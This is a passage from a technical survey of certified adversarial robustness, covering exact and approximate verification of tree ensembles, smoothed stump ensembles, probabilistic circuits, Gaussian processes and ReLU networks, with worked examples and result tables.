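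The robustness came from where the trees put their thresholds. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white, and the robust trees put almost all their thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, where a budget of 0.3 can't push a black or white pixel across. Ordinary trees often split close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change can push one across. Natural photographs have few pixels close to pure black or white, so I don't expect this to work as well on them. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the certified robust error was 74.7%.

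### Exact solvers and the graph method

Kantchelian and colleagues find the exact value for an ordinary ensemble by writing the search as a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each question in the ensemble gets a variable that is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it. Linear conditions keep the answers consistent, so that, for example, an input with x₁ below 0.3 must also have x₁ below 0.45. Other conditions link the answers to the leaves and require the total score to have the wrong sign. A general-purpose solver then finds the smallest change to the input that meets all the conditions.

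Kantchelian and colleagues used this method to compare models on a digit recognition task. Tree ensembles were as accurate as the other models, which included logistic regression, an SVM with an RBF kernel and a three-layer neural network, but were consistently the easiest to fool. They then added adversarial examples to the training data in each round of boosting, more than 11 million in all. The resulting model was the hardest to fool in their comparison and no less accurate.

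Solver time is the main obstacle. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, verified random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9 on tabular data. Verification time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees made verification 10 to more than 1,000 times faster. In the same study, the robust training methods that gave good results with little training time typically produced models that were slow to verify. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) takes a symbolic and compositional approach to the related problem of sensitivity.

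Chen and colleagues replace the solver with a graph:

1. Draw a point for every leaf whose box the norm ball reaches.
2. Connect two points if their boxes overlap.
3. Look for sets of points, one from each tree, in which every pair is connected. Such a set is called a clique.

If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all of them share a common region, which isn't true of shapes in general (three discs can overlap in pairs without having a common point). Each clique therefore corresponds to a combination of leaves that a real input can reach, and the worst clique gives the exact worst case.

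For K trees with n leaves each and d features, the search takes at most the smaller of O(nᴷ) and O((2Kn)ᵈ) steps. This bound is polynomial if the number of trees or the number of features is small and fixed, but it is too large to be useful for 100 trees on the 384 HOG features of Hsain and colleagues' baseline.

For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues stop early. They divide the trees into groups of two to four, find all the cliques within each group, and treat each group as one merged tree. Adding up the worst cases of the merged trees gives a better bound than adding up the worst cases of the original trees, because it accounts for every conflict within a group. Merging the groups again improves the bound further, and merging everything gives the exact answer.

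The table gives average ℓ∞ distances and the time per image for boosted trees on ten-class tasks. Chen and colleagues ran the solver on only 50 images per row because it was slow, and ran the other two methods on 500.

| Model | Attack | Exact (solver) | Graph bound | Solver time | Graph time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 6 min | 5 s |
| MNIST, robust training | 0.367 | 0.264 | 0.253 | 10 min | 13 s |
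| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training | 0.048 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 19 min | 12 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, robust training | 0.153 | 0.091 | 0.071 | 41 min | 18 s |

The graph bound was between 78% and 100% of the exact value here, though on a web spam dataset it was only 66%. The attack's estimate was much less accurate. For the ordinary MNIST model, the attack needed changes of about 18 grey levels, when fewer than 3 are enough. Trees give an attacker no gradient to follow, so a failed attack on a tree ensemble is particularly weak evidence of robustness.

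Letting the solver's whole-number variables take fractional values, a common way to save time, hardly helped. On the ordinary MNIST model it gave a bound of 0.003 and took nearly as long as the exact computation.

### Ensembles built to be easy to verify

Another approach is to train only ensembles that avoid the hard cases. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) require thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than twice the budget apart, and call such ensembles large-spread. Trees A and B above break this rule, since their thresholds are 0.1 apart and twice the budget is 0.2.

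Under this rule, no feature can cross thresholds in two trees, because the input can't be within the budget of both thresholds. Attacks on different trees therefore change different features and never conflict. Suppose 101 trees vote. The verifier computes the smallest attack on each tree, sorts them by size and combines the 51 smallest. If the combined change exceeds the budget, or fewer than 51 trees can be attacked, the label is safe. This method is exact for any ℓp norm, and apart from the sorting it takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

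Ordinary training doesn't produce such ensembles. In the random forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, every pair of trees broke the rule, because trees tend to reuse the same important features and thresholds. Their algorithm picks the trees that break it least and pushes the remaining thresholds apart. It can fail, especially for large ensembles, so they sometimes divide the features into groups and train separate trees on each group.

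The rule becomes stricter as the budget grows. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, at most 16 trees can have thresholds on it with a budget of 8/255, and at most two can with a budget of 0.3. This could be a serious problem with HOG, where the relevant budget is how far the features can move. If a feature from a flat patch can move by more than half its range, at most one tree may use it.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule to boosting. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can push every tree to its worst reachable leaf at the same time, so summing the trees' worst cases is exact and takes linear time. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the problem remains NP-hard even with the rule. Boosted trees differ in both the perturbation needed to change their output and the effect of that change on the score, so choosing which trees to attack is again a knapsack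 problem. In a voting ensemble, every changed vote counts equally, so the attacker can choose the trees that need the smallest perturbations.

Verifying 500 Fashion-MNIST images at a budget of 0.015 took 4 seconds, compared with 3,448 seconds for SILVA, an existing exact verifier, on an ordinary boosted ensemble of the same size. On MNIST, however, SILVA was as fast or faster, and Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation for that.

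### Smoothing a stump ensemble

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier instead of its training rule. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original would give most often if someone added random noise to the input. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, the label can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For most classifiers nobody can compute p exactly, so the verifier typically runs the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each input and gets a certificate with a small chance of being wrong.

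Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, compute p without sampling. In the three-stump example with σ = 0.1, the score is positive if the noisy x₁ is above 0.45, which has probability 0.69. It is also positive if the noisy x₁ is between 0.3 and 0.45 (probability 0.29) and the noisy x₂ is above 0.35 (probability 0.69). So p is 0.69 + 0.29 × 0.69, or about 0.89, and the certified radius is about 0.12. With many features, they round the leaf values to a grid, typically of 100 levels, and build up the score's distribution one feature at a time. Certifying about 2,000 digits with more than 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds.

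The original stumps had an exact ℓ2 radius of only 0.071 at this input. The larger radius applies to the smoothed classifier, so it is useful only if people deploy that classifier. The method doesn't extend to general ensembles of deeper trees.

The next table shows how much accuracy each design loses, in per cent. All the tasks have two classes. "Ordinary" is the clean accuracy of a comparable model without the restriction.

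| Design | Task | Budget | Ordinary | Restricted | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-spread, voting | MNIST 2 or 6 | ℓ∞ 0.015 | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| Large-spread, voting | Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.015 | 96 | 92 | 89 |
| Large-spread, voting | Malware | ℓ∞ 0.015 | 98 | 88 | 88 |
| Large-spread, boosted | MNIST 2 or 6 | ℓ∞ 0.03 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Large-spread, boosted | Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.015 | 97 | 97 | 88 |
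| Smoothed stumps | MNIST 2 or 6 | ℓ2 0.8 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 89.6 |
| Smoothed stumps | Fashion-MNIST shoes | ℓ2 0.4 | 95.0 | 91.0 | 84.5 |

The spread rule seems to reduce accuracy less with boosting, perhaps because later trees can compensate for the accuracy that earlier ones lose. Smoothing greatly improved on the earlier certificates for stumps. Wang and colleagues had certified 23.0% on 2s and 6s at the same ℓ2 budget of 0.8.

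The large-spread results are less impressive as evidence of robustness because the budgets are so small. On the same pair of digits, Andriushchenko and Hein trained trees against their bound, without any spread rule, and reached a certified accuracy of 95.9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, ten times the largest in the table. The rule guarantees fast, exact verification, but training against the bound did more to improve robustness.

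Stumps have another limitation, which the smoothing results don't show. A sum of one-feature functions can't represent a rule such as "an edge here counts only if there is also an edge there". When Andriushchenko and Hein trained stumps and trees of depth 4 against the bound on 2s and 6s, the stumps had a clean error of 3.0% and a robust error of 9.1%, compared with 0.7% and 3.8% for the trees.

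## What exact probabilistic inference adds

Tree ensembles make exact predictions but are hard to verify. Some models also compute exact probabilities, even when part of the evidence is missing, which makes them attractive where people need to trust a model's confidence. It is less clear whether exact probabilities help against an attacker.

### Circuits and Bayesian networks

A probabilistic circuit is a chain of additions and multiplications that computes the joint probability of several variables. It starts from simple distributions over single variables. Product nodes multiply their inputs, and sum nodes take weighted averages. A small circuit for the colour and shape of road signs might be

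P(colour, shape) = 0.6 · P₁(colour) P₁(shape) + 0.4 · P₂(colour) P₂(shape)

Suppose P₁ gives red 0.9 and circle 0.8, while P₂ gives red 0.2 and circle 0.3. The probability of a red circle is then 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.456. We can replace both shape factors with 1 to get the probability of red for any shape, because the shape probabilities in each distribution add up to 1. That gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so a red sign is a circle with probability 0.456 / 0.62, or about 0.74. With 100 yes-or-no variables, this method still takes one pass through the circuit, whereas adding up every combination could take 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

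The shortcut works if the circuit is decomposable and smooth. In a decomposable circuit, the inputs of each product node cover different variables, so each input can be summed separately. In a smooth circuit, the inputs of each sum node all cover the same variables. Other calculations need more structure. For example, finding the most probable complete assignment also requires determinism, which means that at most one input of each sum node is non-zero for any complete assignment. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) explains that different combinations of such conditions make different calculations tractable.

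A Bayesian network describes a joint distribution as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each variable given the variables it depends on. Computing a marginal probability from it is #P-complete in the worst case, which is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, but feasible for small networks. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) converts Bayesian networks into circuits to make this computation easier.

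All these calculations take the evidence as given, but a verifier has to search within the attacker's budget for the evidence that makes the correct label least probable.

### A circuit on top of a neural network

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study a classifier that uses a circuit only for its last step. A neural network looks at the image and gives probabilities for attributes such as colour, shape and symbol. The circuit then gives the probability of each class for every combination of attributes a, and the classifier adds these up:

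P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) · P(y | a)

In the terms used for HOG pipelines, the neural network is the feature map and the circuit is the head.

Their main theorem uses total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For an image x and an altered image x′,

TV( P(y | x), P(y | x′) ) ≤ TV( P(a | x), P(a | x′) )

An attacker can change the class probabilities by no more than the attribute probabilities, because the attacker can change only P(a | x), while the circuit's P(y | a) stays fixed. If an attack moves a total probability of t from some attribute combinations to others, it moves at most t between classes, since the class probabilities for each combination add up to 1. The circuit's Lipschitz constant in the composition rule is therefore at most 1.

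The theorem can be used to build a certificate. If the attribute distribution can move by at most t, the leading class's probability falls by at most t and any other class's rises by at most t, so the label cannot change when the lead is larger than 2t. But the bound t has to be proved for the neural network.

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to (red, circle, slash), a no-entry sign, and 0.1 to (blue, circle, slash). The circuit gives "no entry" a probability of 0.95 for the red combination and 0.05 for the blue one, so the sign is "no entry" with probability 0.86. An attack on the colour changes the network's probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, and the probability of "no entry" falls to 0.41, which flips the label if there is only one other class. The circuit's calculation is exact in both cases, but the second result is wrong because the network's colour probabilities are wrong.

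Chen and Zhao conclude that the robustness of the whole model depends only on the attribute network. This is true of their bound, but the actual change in the output also depends on the circuit. In this example, the output changed by 0.45 when the attributes moved by 0.5, but it would not have changed at all if the circuit had ignored the attributes.

The same bound holds for any fixed table that gives class probabilities for each attribute combination, even one produced by another neural network, so exact inference in a circuit adds nothing to it. Exact inference also doesn't correct errors in perception.

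### Attributes as an error-correcting code

Chen and Zhao's robust variant does repair some errors. It keeps the same neural network and circuit but combines them differently, in the way an error-correcting code recovers a message with a few wrong bits. For each class, it lists the attribute combinations that are common in the data. Let d be the smallest number of attributes in which listed combinations from two different classes differ. If at most

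r = ⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋

attributes are wrong, the result is still closer to a combination of the correct class than to one of any other class. The variant therefore adds up the probability of every combination within r of a class's list, and treats that whole neighbourhood like the listed combinations.

In the no-entry example, suppose the only other class is (blue, square, arrow). All three attributes differ, so d is 3 and r is 1. If an attacker turns red into blue, the network receives (blue, circle, slash), which is one step from "no entry" and two from the other class. The variant still outputs "no entry". If the attacker also turns the circle into a square, the result is closer to the other class, and the variant misclassifies the sign.

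Now suppose the other class is (blue, circle, arrow). Then d is 2 and r is 0. After the attack on the colour, (blue, circle, slash) differs from each class in one attribute. The combination is clearly suspicious, but there is no way to tell which attribute is wrong.

When attributes have probabilities instead of definite values, the repair is gradual. Suppose the network gives red a probability of 0.9, and circle and slash 0.95 each. An attack that lowers red to 0.1 reduces the probability of the exact combination (red, circle, slash) from 0.81 to 0.09. With d = 3, the probability that at least two of the three attributes are right falls only from 0.988 to 0.912.

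The bound proved for this variant is much less informative than the example. Chen and Zhao prove that the class distribution changes, in total variation distance, by no more than the largest relative change in any neighbourhood's probability. If each attribute has two possible values, the probability of the other class's neighbourhood grows from 0.012 to 0.088. This puts the bound above 6, although total variation distance can never exceed 1.

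They also prove a theorem meant to show that the variant is more robust than the original. It assumes a randomised network that limits the relative change in each attribute's probability, so that the probability of any combination changes by at most a fraction α. Their bound is α for the variant, and α times half the number of attribute combinations for the original. But the same assumption gives a better bound for the original. If each P(a | x) changes by at most α · P(a | x), the changes add up to at most α, and the total variation distance, which is half their sum, is at most α/2. The theorem therefore doesn't show which design is more robust.

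### What the attacks measured

The evidence that the variant helps is experimental. Chen and Zhao built four datasets in which the classes differ in several attributes. In the MNIST tasks, each image shows digits side by side and the label is their sum. Accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset | Attributes | d | r | Original, clean | Robust variant, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add3 | 3 digits | 3 | 1 | 99.32 | 99.37 |
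| MNIST-Add5 | 5 digits | 5 | 2 | 99.40 | 99.51 |
| CelebA-Syn | 8 facial features | 4 | 1 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| GTSRB-Sub | 4 features of road signs | 3 | 1 | 99.57 | 99.49 |

The attacks ran 50 steps of PGD against the attribute network, usually attacking one attribute at a time. On MNIST-Add5 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11 (28 grey levels), the network almost never recognised the attacked digit correctly. The original design's accuracy fell below 40%, while the variant's stayed above 80%. With an ℓ2 budget of 11, the variant scored over 80% and the original less than 60%. The variant's advantage tended to shrink when the attacks covered more than r attributes.

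The two designs did about equally well on both CelebA-Syn and the road signs. On the road signs, attacking any one attribute greatly lowered the accuracy for the others. Chen and Zhao suspect that the network uses one attribute to guess another, because some attributes occur together in that dataset. For example, every diamond is white. An error-correcting code helps only if an attacker has to break the attributes separately. Training on adversarial examples reduced the effect of attacking one attribute on the others.

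These results may overstate the variant's robustness, because the attacks were designed to cause errors in the attributes without regard to the final label. An attacker who follows the gradient of the class score through the whole pipeline could choose which attributes to change and what to change them to.

The datasets also suit the method. MNIST-Add3 uses only ten of the 1,000 possible combinations of three digits. If it used all of them, changing one digit would change the sum, so d would be 1 and the variant could not tolerate any errors. The full road-sign dataset also has d = 1. Chen and Zhao suggest raising d by listing an attribute more than once, but an attack that makes the network misclassify the colour would probably have the same effect on every copy of that attribute.

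Setting r too high can produce robustness without accuracy. With r = 5 on MNIST-Add5, every neighbourhood contains every combination, so the image no longer affects the answer. Accuracy was 29.9% with and without the attack.

### Logical rules that connect several networks

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, correct perception errors with logical rules. Several neural networks, which they call sensors, each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture shows a cat or whether it shows an animal. A Markov logic network then combines the answers using weighted rules, such as "every cat is an animal". The greater the total weight of the rules a set of answers satisfies, the more probable that set is. To get a picture of a car classified as a cat, an attacker now has to fool the animal sensor as well as the cat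 sensor.

The certificate starts with a bound on each sensor, which comes from randomised smoothing. If a smoothed sensor outputs probability p, its output under an ℓ2 perturbation of size C stays between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ). For p = 0.9 and C = σ, these bounds are 0.61 and 0.99. Increasing C to 2σ reduces the lower bound to 0.24.

The next step is to bound the final answer over all sensor outputs in these ranges. The probability of "yes" is a ratio Z₁/Z₂, where Z₂ is the sum of the weights of all assignments and Z₁ is the sum for only those in which the answer is yes. Yang and colleagues find the largest log Z₁ and the smallest log Z₂ separately. This could combine two different perturbations that the attacker can't make at once, so they add a multiplier λ for each sensor to link the two perturbations, and any choice of λ gives a valid bound.

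Suppose there is one sensor and no rules, and the sensor's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), can lie anywhere between 1 and 3. The highest possible output is about 0.95. With λ = 0, the bound is e³/(1 + e), or about 5.4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With λ = −1, the bound equals the highest possible output.

Exact inference contributes directly to this method's certificate, which assumes exact values of Z₁ and Z₂. But exact inference is #P-complete for Markov logic networks in general, and Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is at least as hard as inference. Even when inference is easy, the bound may be loose because finding the worst case is a non-convex problem.

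For Bayesian networks shaped like binary trees, the worst case can be computed exactly. The probability at a node is linear in the probability of each of its two inputs, so its maximum and minimum occur at the ends of the inputs' ranges. The paper's method gets this wrong because it also accepts a point inside the ranges. Suppose a node is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and each input has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The method gives a maximum of 0.5, but input probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.52.

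Yang and colleagues tested Markov logic networks on photographs of 18 kinds of primate. They trained 25 sensors, one for each kind and one for each of seven groups, such as monkeys. The rules specified which groups contain which animals and which categories exclude each other. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for smoothing noise of σ = 0.25.

| ℓ2 budget | Sensors attacked | With rules | Without rules |
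|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 85.0 | 53.1 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 60.3 | 52.4 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 76.2 | 20.2 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 34.2 | 20.0 |

The rules helped a great deal when most sensors were intact, as expected of a form of error correction. But these figures cover attacks on at most half of the 25 sensors, and a single perturbation reaches all of them because they all receive the same photograph. The figures without rules hardly depend on the share attacked, so they probably describe attacked sensors alone, while the pipeline also benefits from the intact ones. The rules also have gaps. For example, if an attacker completely fools the gorilla sensor, nothing in the hierarchy separates a gorilla from an orangutan.

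In a second test, on stock prices in news articles, Yang and colleagues attacked every sensor by lowering its confidence directly instead of changing the text, so the guarantees cover only the reasoning step. When they lowered confidence by 0.5, certified accuracy was 100% with rules and 94.7% without. When they lowered it by 0.9, certified accuracy was 58.8% with rules and 38.4% without. The 94.7% is higher than the 91.3% they report without rules or an attack, so the two figures can't use the same measure.

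### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. After training, it gives a mean and a variance for the function's value at any input x. The mean is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points,

μ(x) = Σ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

which has the same form as the score of a kernel SVM. For regression (predicting a number), both the mean and the variance are exact under the usual assumption of Gaussian noise. For classification, there is no exact formula, so the model's probabilities are themselves approximate. A certificate then applies to the approximate model, which is also the one that people deploy.

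Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, explain that even with these formulas, nobody can compute the worst case over a region directly, because it is a non-linear optimisation problem with no general solution method. They approach it step by step with branch and bound, which Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, extend to regression and to more kernels:

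1. Take the box of all allowed images and bound the mean and variance over it. These give a lower bound on the smallest probability that the current label can have.
2. Evaluate the model at a point in the box, which gives an upper bound on that smallest probability.
3. If the bounds are too far apart, cut the box in two along one pixel and repeat, starting with the part that has the lowest bound.

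In a common two-class model, the probability of the label is Φ(μ / √(1 + v)), where μ is the mean and v is the variance. If the mean stays above 0.5 and the variance stays below 0.8 throughout a box, the probability is at least Φ(0.5 / √1.8), or about 0.65, and the box is safe. If the lower bound on the mean is −0.2, the verifier has to split the box further.

The formula gives a probability above one half exactly when the mean is positive. The variance therefore doesn't affect the label, so certifying the label means bounding a sum of similarities, as for a kernel SVM. The regression certificate also covers only the mean. Neither certificate uses the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimate, though it may be useful for other reasons.

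Patanè and colleagues prove that the bounds come within any chosen tolerance of the true worst case after finitely many steps. Every intermediate bound is valid, so the verifier can stop early and still be sound. Running it longer settles every input except those whose worst case lies within the tolerance of the decision threshold.

But the running time can grow exponentially with the number of pixels the attacker may change. Splitting each pixel's range in half once produces 2¹⁹⁶ (about 10⁵⁹) boxes for a 14 by 14 image, but only 1,024 for ten pixels. Patanè and colleagues therefore shrank MNIST digits to 14 by 14 and let the attacker change only pixels that SIFT had selected, ten of them in the example they show. Their model distinguished 3s from 8s with about 98% accuracy, but a certificate for ten pixels doesn't cover an attacker who can change all 196.

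Within those limits, the method found adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. For one point in an artificial dataset, the gradient led away from the decision boundary, so the attack failed at every budget even though an adversarial example existed.

### Uncertain models and shifted data

Exact inference contributes most when the uncertainty is about the world rather than the pixels. Wijk and colleagues consider a disease with three strains, only one of which is severe, accounting for at most 10% of cases. The test is positive in half of the severe cases, and symptoms appear in between 40% and 80% of them. A hospital treats patients when the test and the symptoms agree. In severe cases they disagree half the time, whatever the true rate of symptoms, so the probability that a patient has the severe strain and goes untreated is at most 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

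For larger networks, Wijk and colleagues compile the model into a circuit and compute a guaranteed upper bound in time proportional to the circuit's size. The bound holds for every combination of parameters in the stated ranges. A hospital could use it to judge how badly its rule could perform in a new region, but not whether someone could fool a scanner by altering an image.

In *PETER*, Ciotinga, Dai and Choi (2026) adjust a trained circuit, without using any training data, so that it still assigns high probability to data from a somewhat different distribution. They measure the shift by Wasserstein distance, the average distance data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

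Such a budget limits the average change across inputs, not the change to each image. An average shift of one bit allows 1% of the inputs to change by 100 bits each if the rest stay the same. The goal is also an average, the mean log-likelihood, so a circuit can meet it and still handle a particular input badly.

Tests on binary data by Ciotinga and colleagues show that computing a likelihood exactly does not make it stable. On the Plants dataset, an ordinary circuit had an average log-likelihood of −14.5. This fell to −32.4 when five random bits were flipped in each record, and to −52.4 when an attack chose the five bits. PETER's adjusted circuit averaged −17.2 on clean data, −27.5 after random flips and −33.3 on the attacked records. Those records came from the attack on the ordinary circuit, so an attack aimed at the adjusted circuit could lower its likelihood further.

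They write that PETER beat an earlier robust training method on most of the attacked datasets, but it was ahead in only 10 of the 21 comparisons in their table. It won six of the seven comparisons with one flipped bit and one of the seven with five flipped bits. They suggest that PETER falls behind because it replaces the Wasserstein distance with an upper bound that circuits can compute exactly, so fewer distributions fall within the budget and the worst one may be excluded. PETER also searches for the worst distribution by gradient descent, with no proof that the search finds it.

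## Certifying a deep network

Several of the exact-inference pipelines began with a neural network, and their guarantees depended on a proven bound for that network. Such bounds exist, so deep networks can have some guarantees. The methods for proving these bounds differ in how large a perturbation they can cover and how much computation each image takes.

### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that proving linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) extended this to adversarial examples, showing that deciding whether any allowed perturbation changes a ReLU network's label is NP-complete for every ℓp norm. Like the proof for tree ensembles, this one is a reduction from 3-SAT. It works because a ReLU network can compute any logical formula.

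A small construction shows how. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and the attacker starts from the point where every input is 0.5, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. For the clause "a or not b or c", the network computes 1 − ReLU(b − a − c). When all three inputs are 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. For each variable, the network also computes |2a − 1|, which takes two ReLUs and reaches 1 only when a is exactly 0 or 1. It outputs "yes" if all these numbers add up to the number of clauses plus the number of variables, the highest possible total. At the starting point every |2a − 1| is 0, so the output is "no". An attacker can change it to "yes" only by finding values that satisfy every clause.

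The theorem covers the worst case over all networks, including ones built to encode logic puzzles. A network trained on photographs may be much easier to certify. For a particular network and image, the difficulty depends on how many ReLUs are unstable, meaning that their input is negative for some allowed perturbations and positive for others. A stable ReLU either always outputs zero or always passes its input on, so it behaves like a linear function. With k unstable ReLUs, the network has at most 2ᵏ linear pieces inside the ball, and finding the worst case on one piece under an ℓ∞ budget is a linear programme. Ten unstable ReLUs give at most 1,024 programmes, but a hundred could give about 10³⁰.

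Exact verification is NP-hard for both deep networks and tree ensembles. But a verifier that may leave some safe images uncertified can run in polynomial time and still be sound.

Marro and Lombardi's main result is a proof that training a robust network is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even if the network has to be robust on only one image. An attacker needs to find only one allowed image that the network mislabels. Training has to find weights for which the network mislabels no allowed image, and checking each choice of weights is itself a search for a mislabelled image. Complexity theorists conjecture that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems would stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in one step. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry between attack and training helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. It may, but the proof again concerns the worst case and doesn't show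 that any particular defence failed for this reason.

Much of the asymmetry disappears once training is over. For a fixed network, an image is safe exactly when the ball around it contains no adversarial example, so a solver that searches the whole ball either finds one or proves the image safe. The attacker still has one advantage, because anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network once, while it is not known whether every safe image has a similarly short proof of safety.

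A defence that works at prediction time can reverse the asymmetry. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack runs an attack on each incoming image to check whether an adversarial example lies within the budget. If that attack is exact, running the defence is NP-hard, but fooling it with a larger perturbation is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. Faster, inexact attacks make the defence practical but unsound, though they can still closely estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. On small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best result from a pool of seven attacks was on average only 2% to 5% above the true minimum. The attack that Chen and colleagues tried on boosted trees was much less accurate.

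### Searching every case

Complete verifiers for networks use the same kind of search as those for tree ensembles. In a mixed-integer programme, each unstable ReLU gets a variable a that is 1 if the ReLU passes its input on and 0 if it outputs zero. If the input s lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then the output z has to satisfy

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ s,  z ≤ u·a,  z ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

These conditions force z = s when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0. A general-purpose solver then searches for the perturbation that most reduces the correct label's lead.

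Branch and bound works here much as it does for Gaussian processes. When a quick bound on the lead is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, with one unstable ReLU on or off, instead of cutting the box of allowed images along a pixel.

The leading program of this kind is α,β-CROWN. Le and Cao (2026) report in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that it won the annual competition for neural network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025. In the 2025 competition, it solved the vast majority of its successful cases within five minutes.

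A complete verifier becomes incomplete under a time limit. If it runs out of time on an image, that image stays uncertified, which lowers the certified accuracy but doesn't produce a false certificate. A verifier can also run out of memory. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, ran α,β-CROWN on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. It ran out of memory on two small MNIST networks, with about 166,000 parameters each, when the perturbation budget was one and a half times the one used in training.

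### Bounding layer by layer

The quick bounds inside these searches are useful on their own. Interval bound propagation is the simplest. Like SAVer's basic method for kernel SVMs, it works with ranges of values, which it carries through the network one layer at a time. If a layer computes Wx + b, and its inputs lie within r of the centre μ, then its outputs have

centre Wμ + b  and  radius |W| r

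where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. A ReLU then sets any negative end of a range to zero. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives these formulas for any affine layer, which includes convolutions. Since one calculation carries the centres and another the radii, certifying an image takes about as much computing as two predictions.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. The image is (0.6, 0.5), the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, and the network answers "car" when the score is positive:

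- s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂
- z₁ = ReLU(s₁) and z₂ = ReLU(s₂)
- score = z₁ − z₂ − 0.7

The first neuron's input has centre 1.1 and radius 0.2, so z₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.3. The second neuron's input has centre 0.1 and the same radius, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The ReLU is therefore unstable, and z₂ lies between 0 and 0.3. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the verifier can't certify the image.

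But the image is safe, because the attacker would have to lower x₁ to 0.5 to bring z₁ down to 0.9 and raise x₁ to 0.7 to bring z₂ up to 0.3, and x₁ can't have both values at once. Intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same pixel.

Linear bounds keep some of that information. The verifier draws a straight line above the unstable ReLU, from its value at −0.1 to its value at 0.3, which gives z₂ ≤ 0.75s₂ + 0.075. Substituting this into the score gives

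score ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.775

which is at least 0.05 for every allowed input. That is enough for a certificate. Branch and bound gets the exact answer with one split. If the second ReLU is on, the score is 2x₂ − 0.7, which is at least 0.1. If it is off, the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, which is at least 0.2. The true worst case is 0.1.

Linear bounds still treat each ReLU separately, so they allow combinations of neuron values that can't occur together. A semidefinite relaxation adds a variable for the product of every pair of values and requires all the products to be consistent with each other. The relaxation gives much tighter bounds but takes far longer to solve.

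In October 2026, Maleki and colleagues proposed a compromise that keeps at most 32 products per hidden layer. For each chosen pair of values p and q, the solver has separate variables for pq, p² and q², and requires the square of the first to be no larger than the product of the other two. The true values always meet this condition, so the bound is sound. The condition is a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle much faster than a semidefinite one.

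On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1, linear bounds certified 12% of the images, the new method 52% and the semidefinite relaxation 86%. The new method took 19 seconds per image, and the semidefinite relaxation took five and a half hours. A cascade that used slower verifiers only for rival classes the faster ones couldn't rule out also certified 86%, in 45 minutes per image. The network had been trained with a semidefinite bound, which probably favoured the semidefinite verifier.

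On networks trained to be easy to verify, the new method certified slightly more images on average than α,β-CROWN. That result depends on the two-minute limit Maleki and colleagues set for each property α,β-CROWN checked. α,β-CROWN is a complete verifier, so with enough time and memory it would certify every safe image.

### Training a network to be easy to bound

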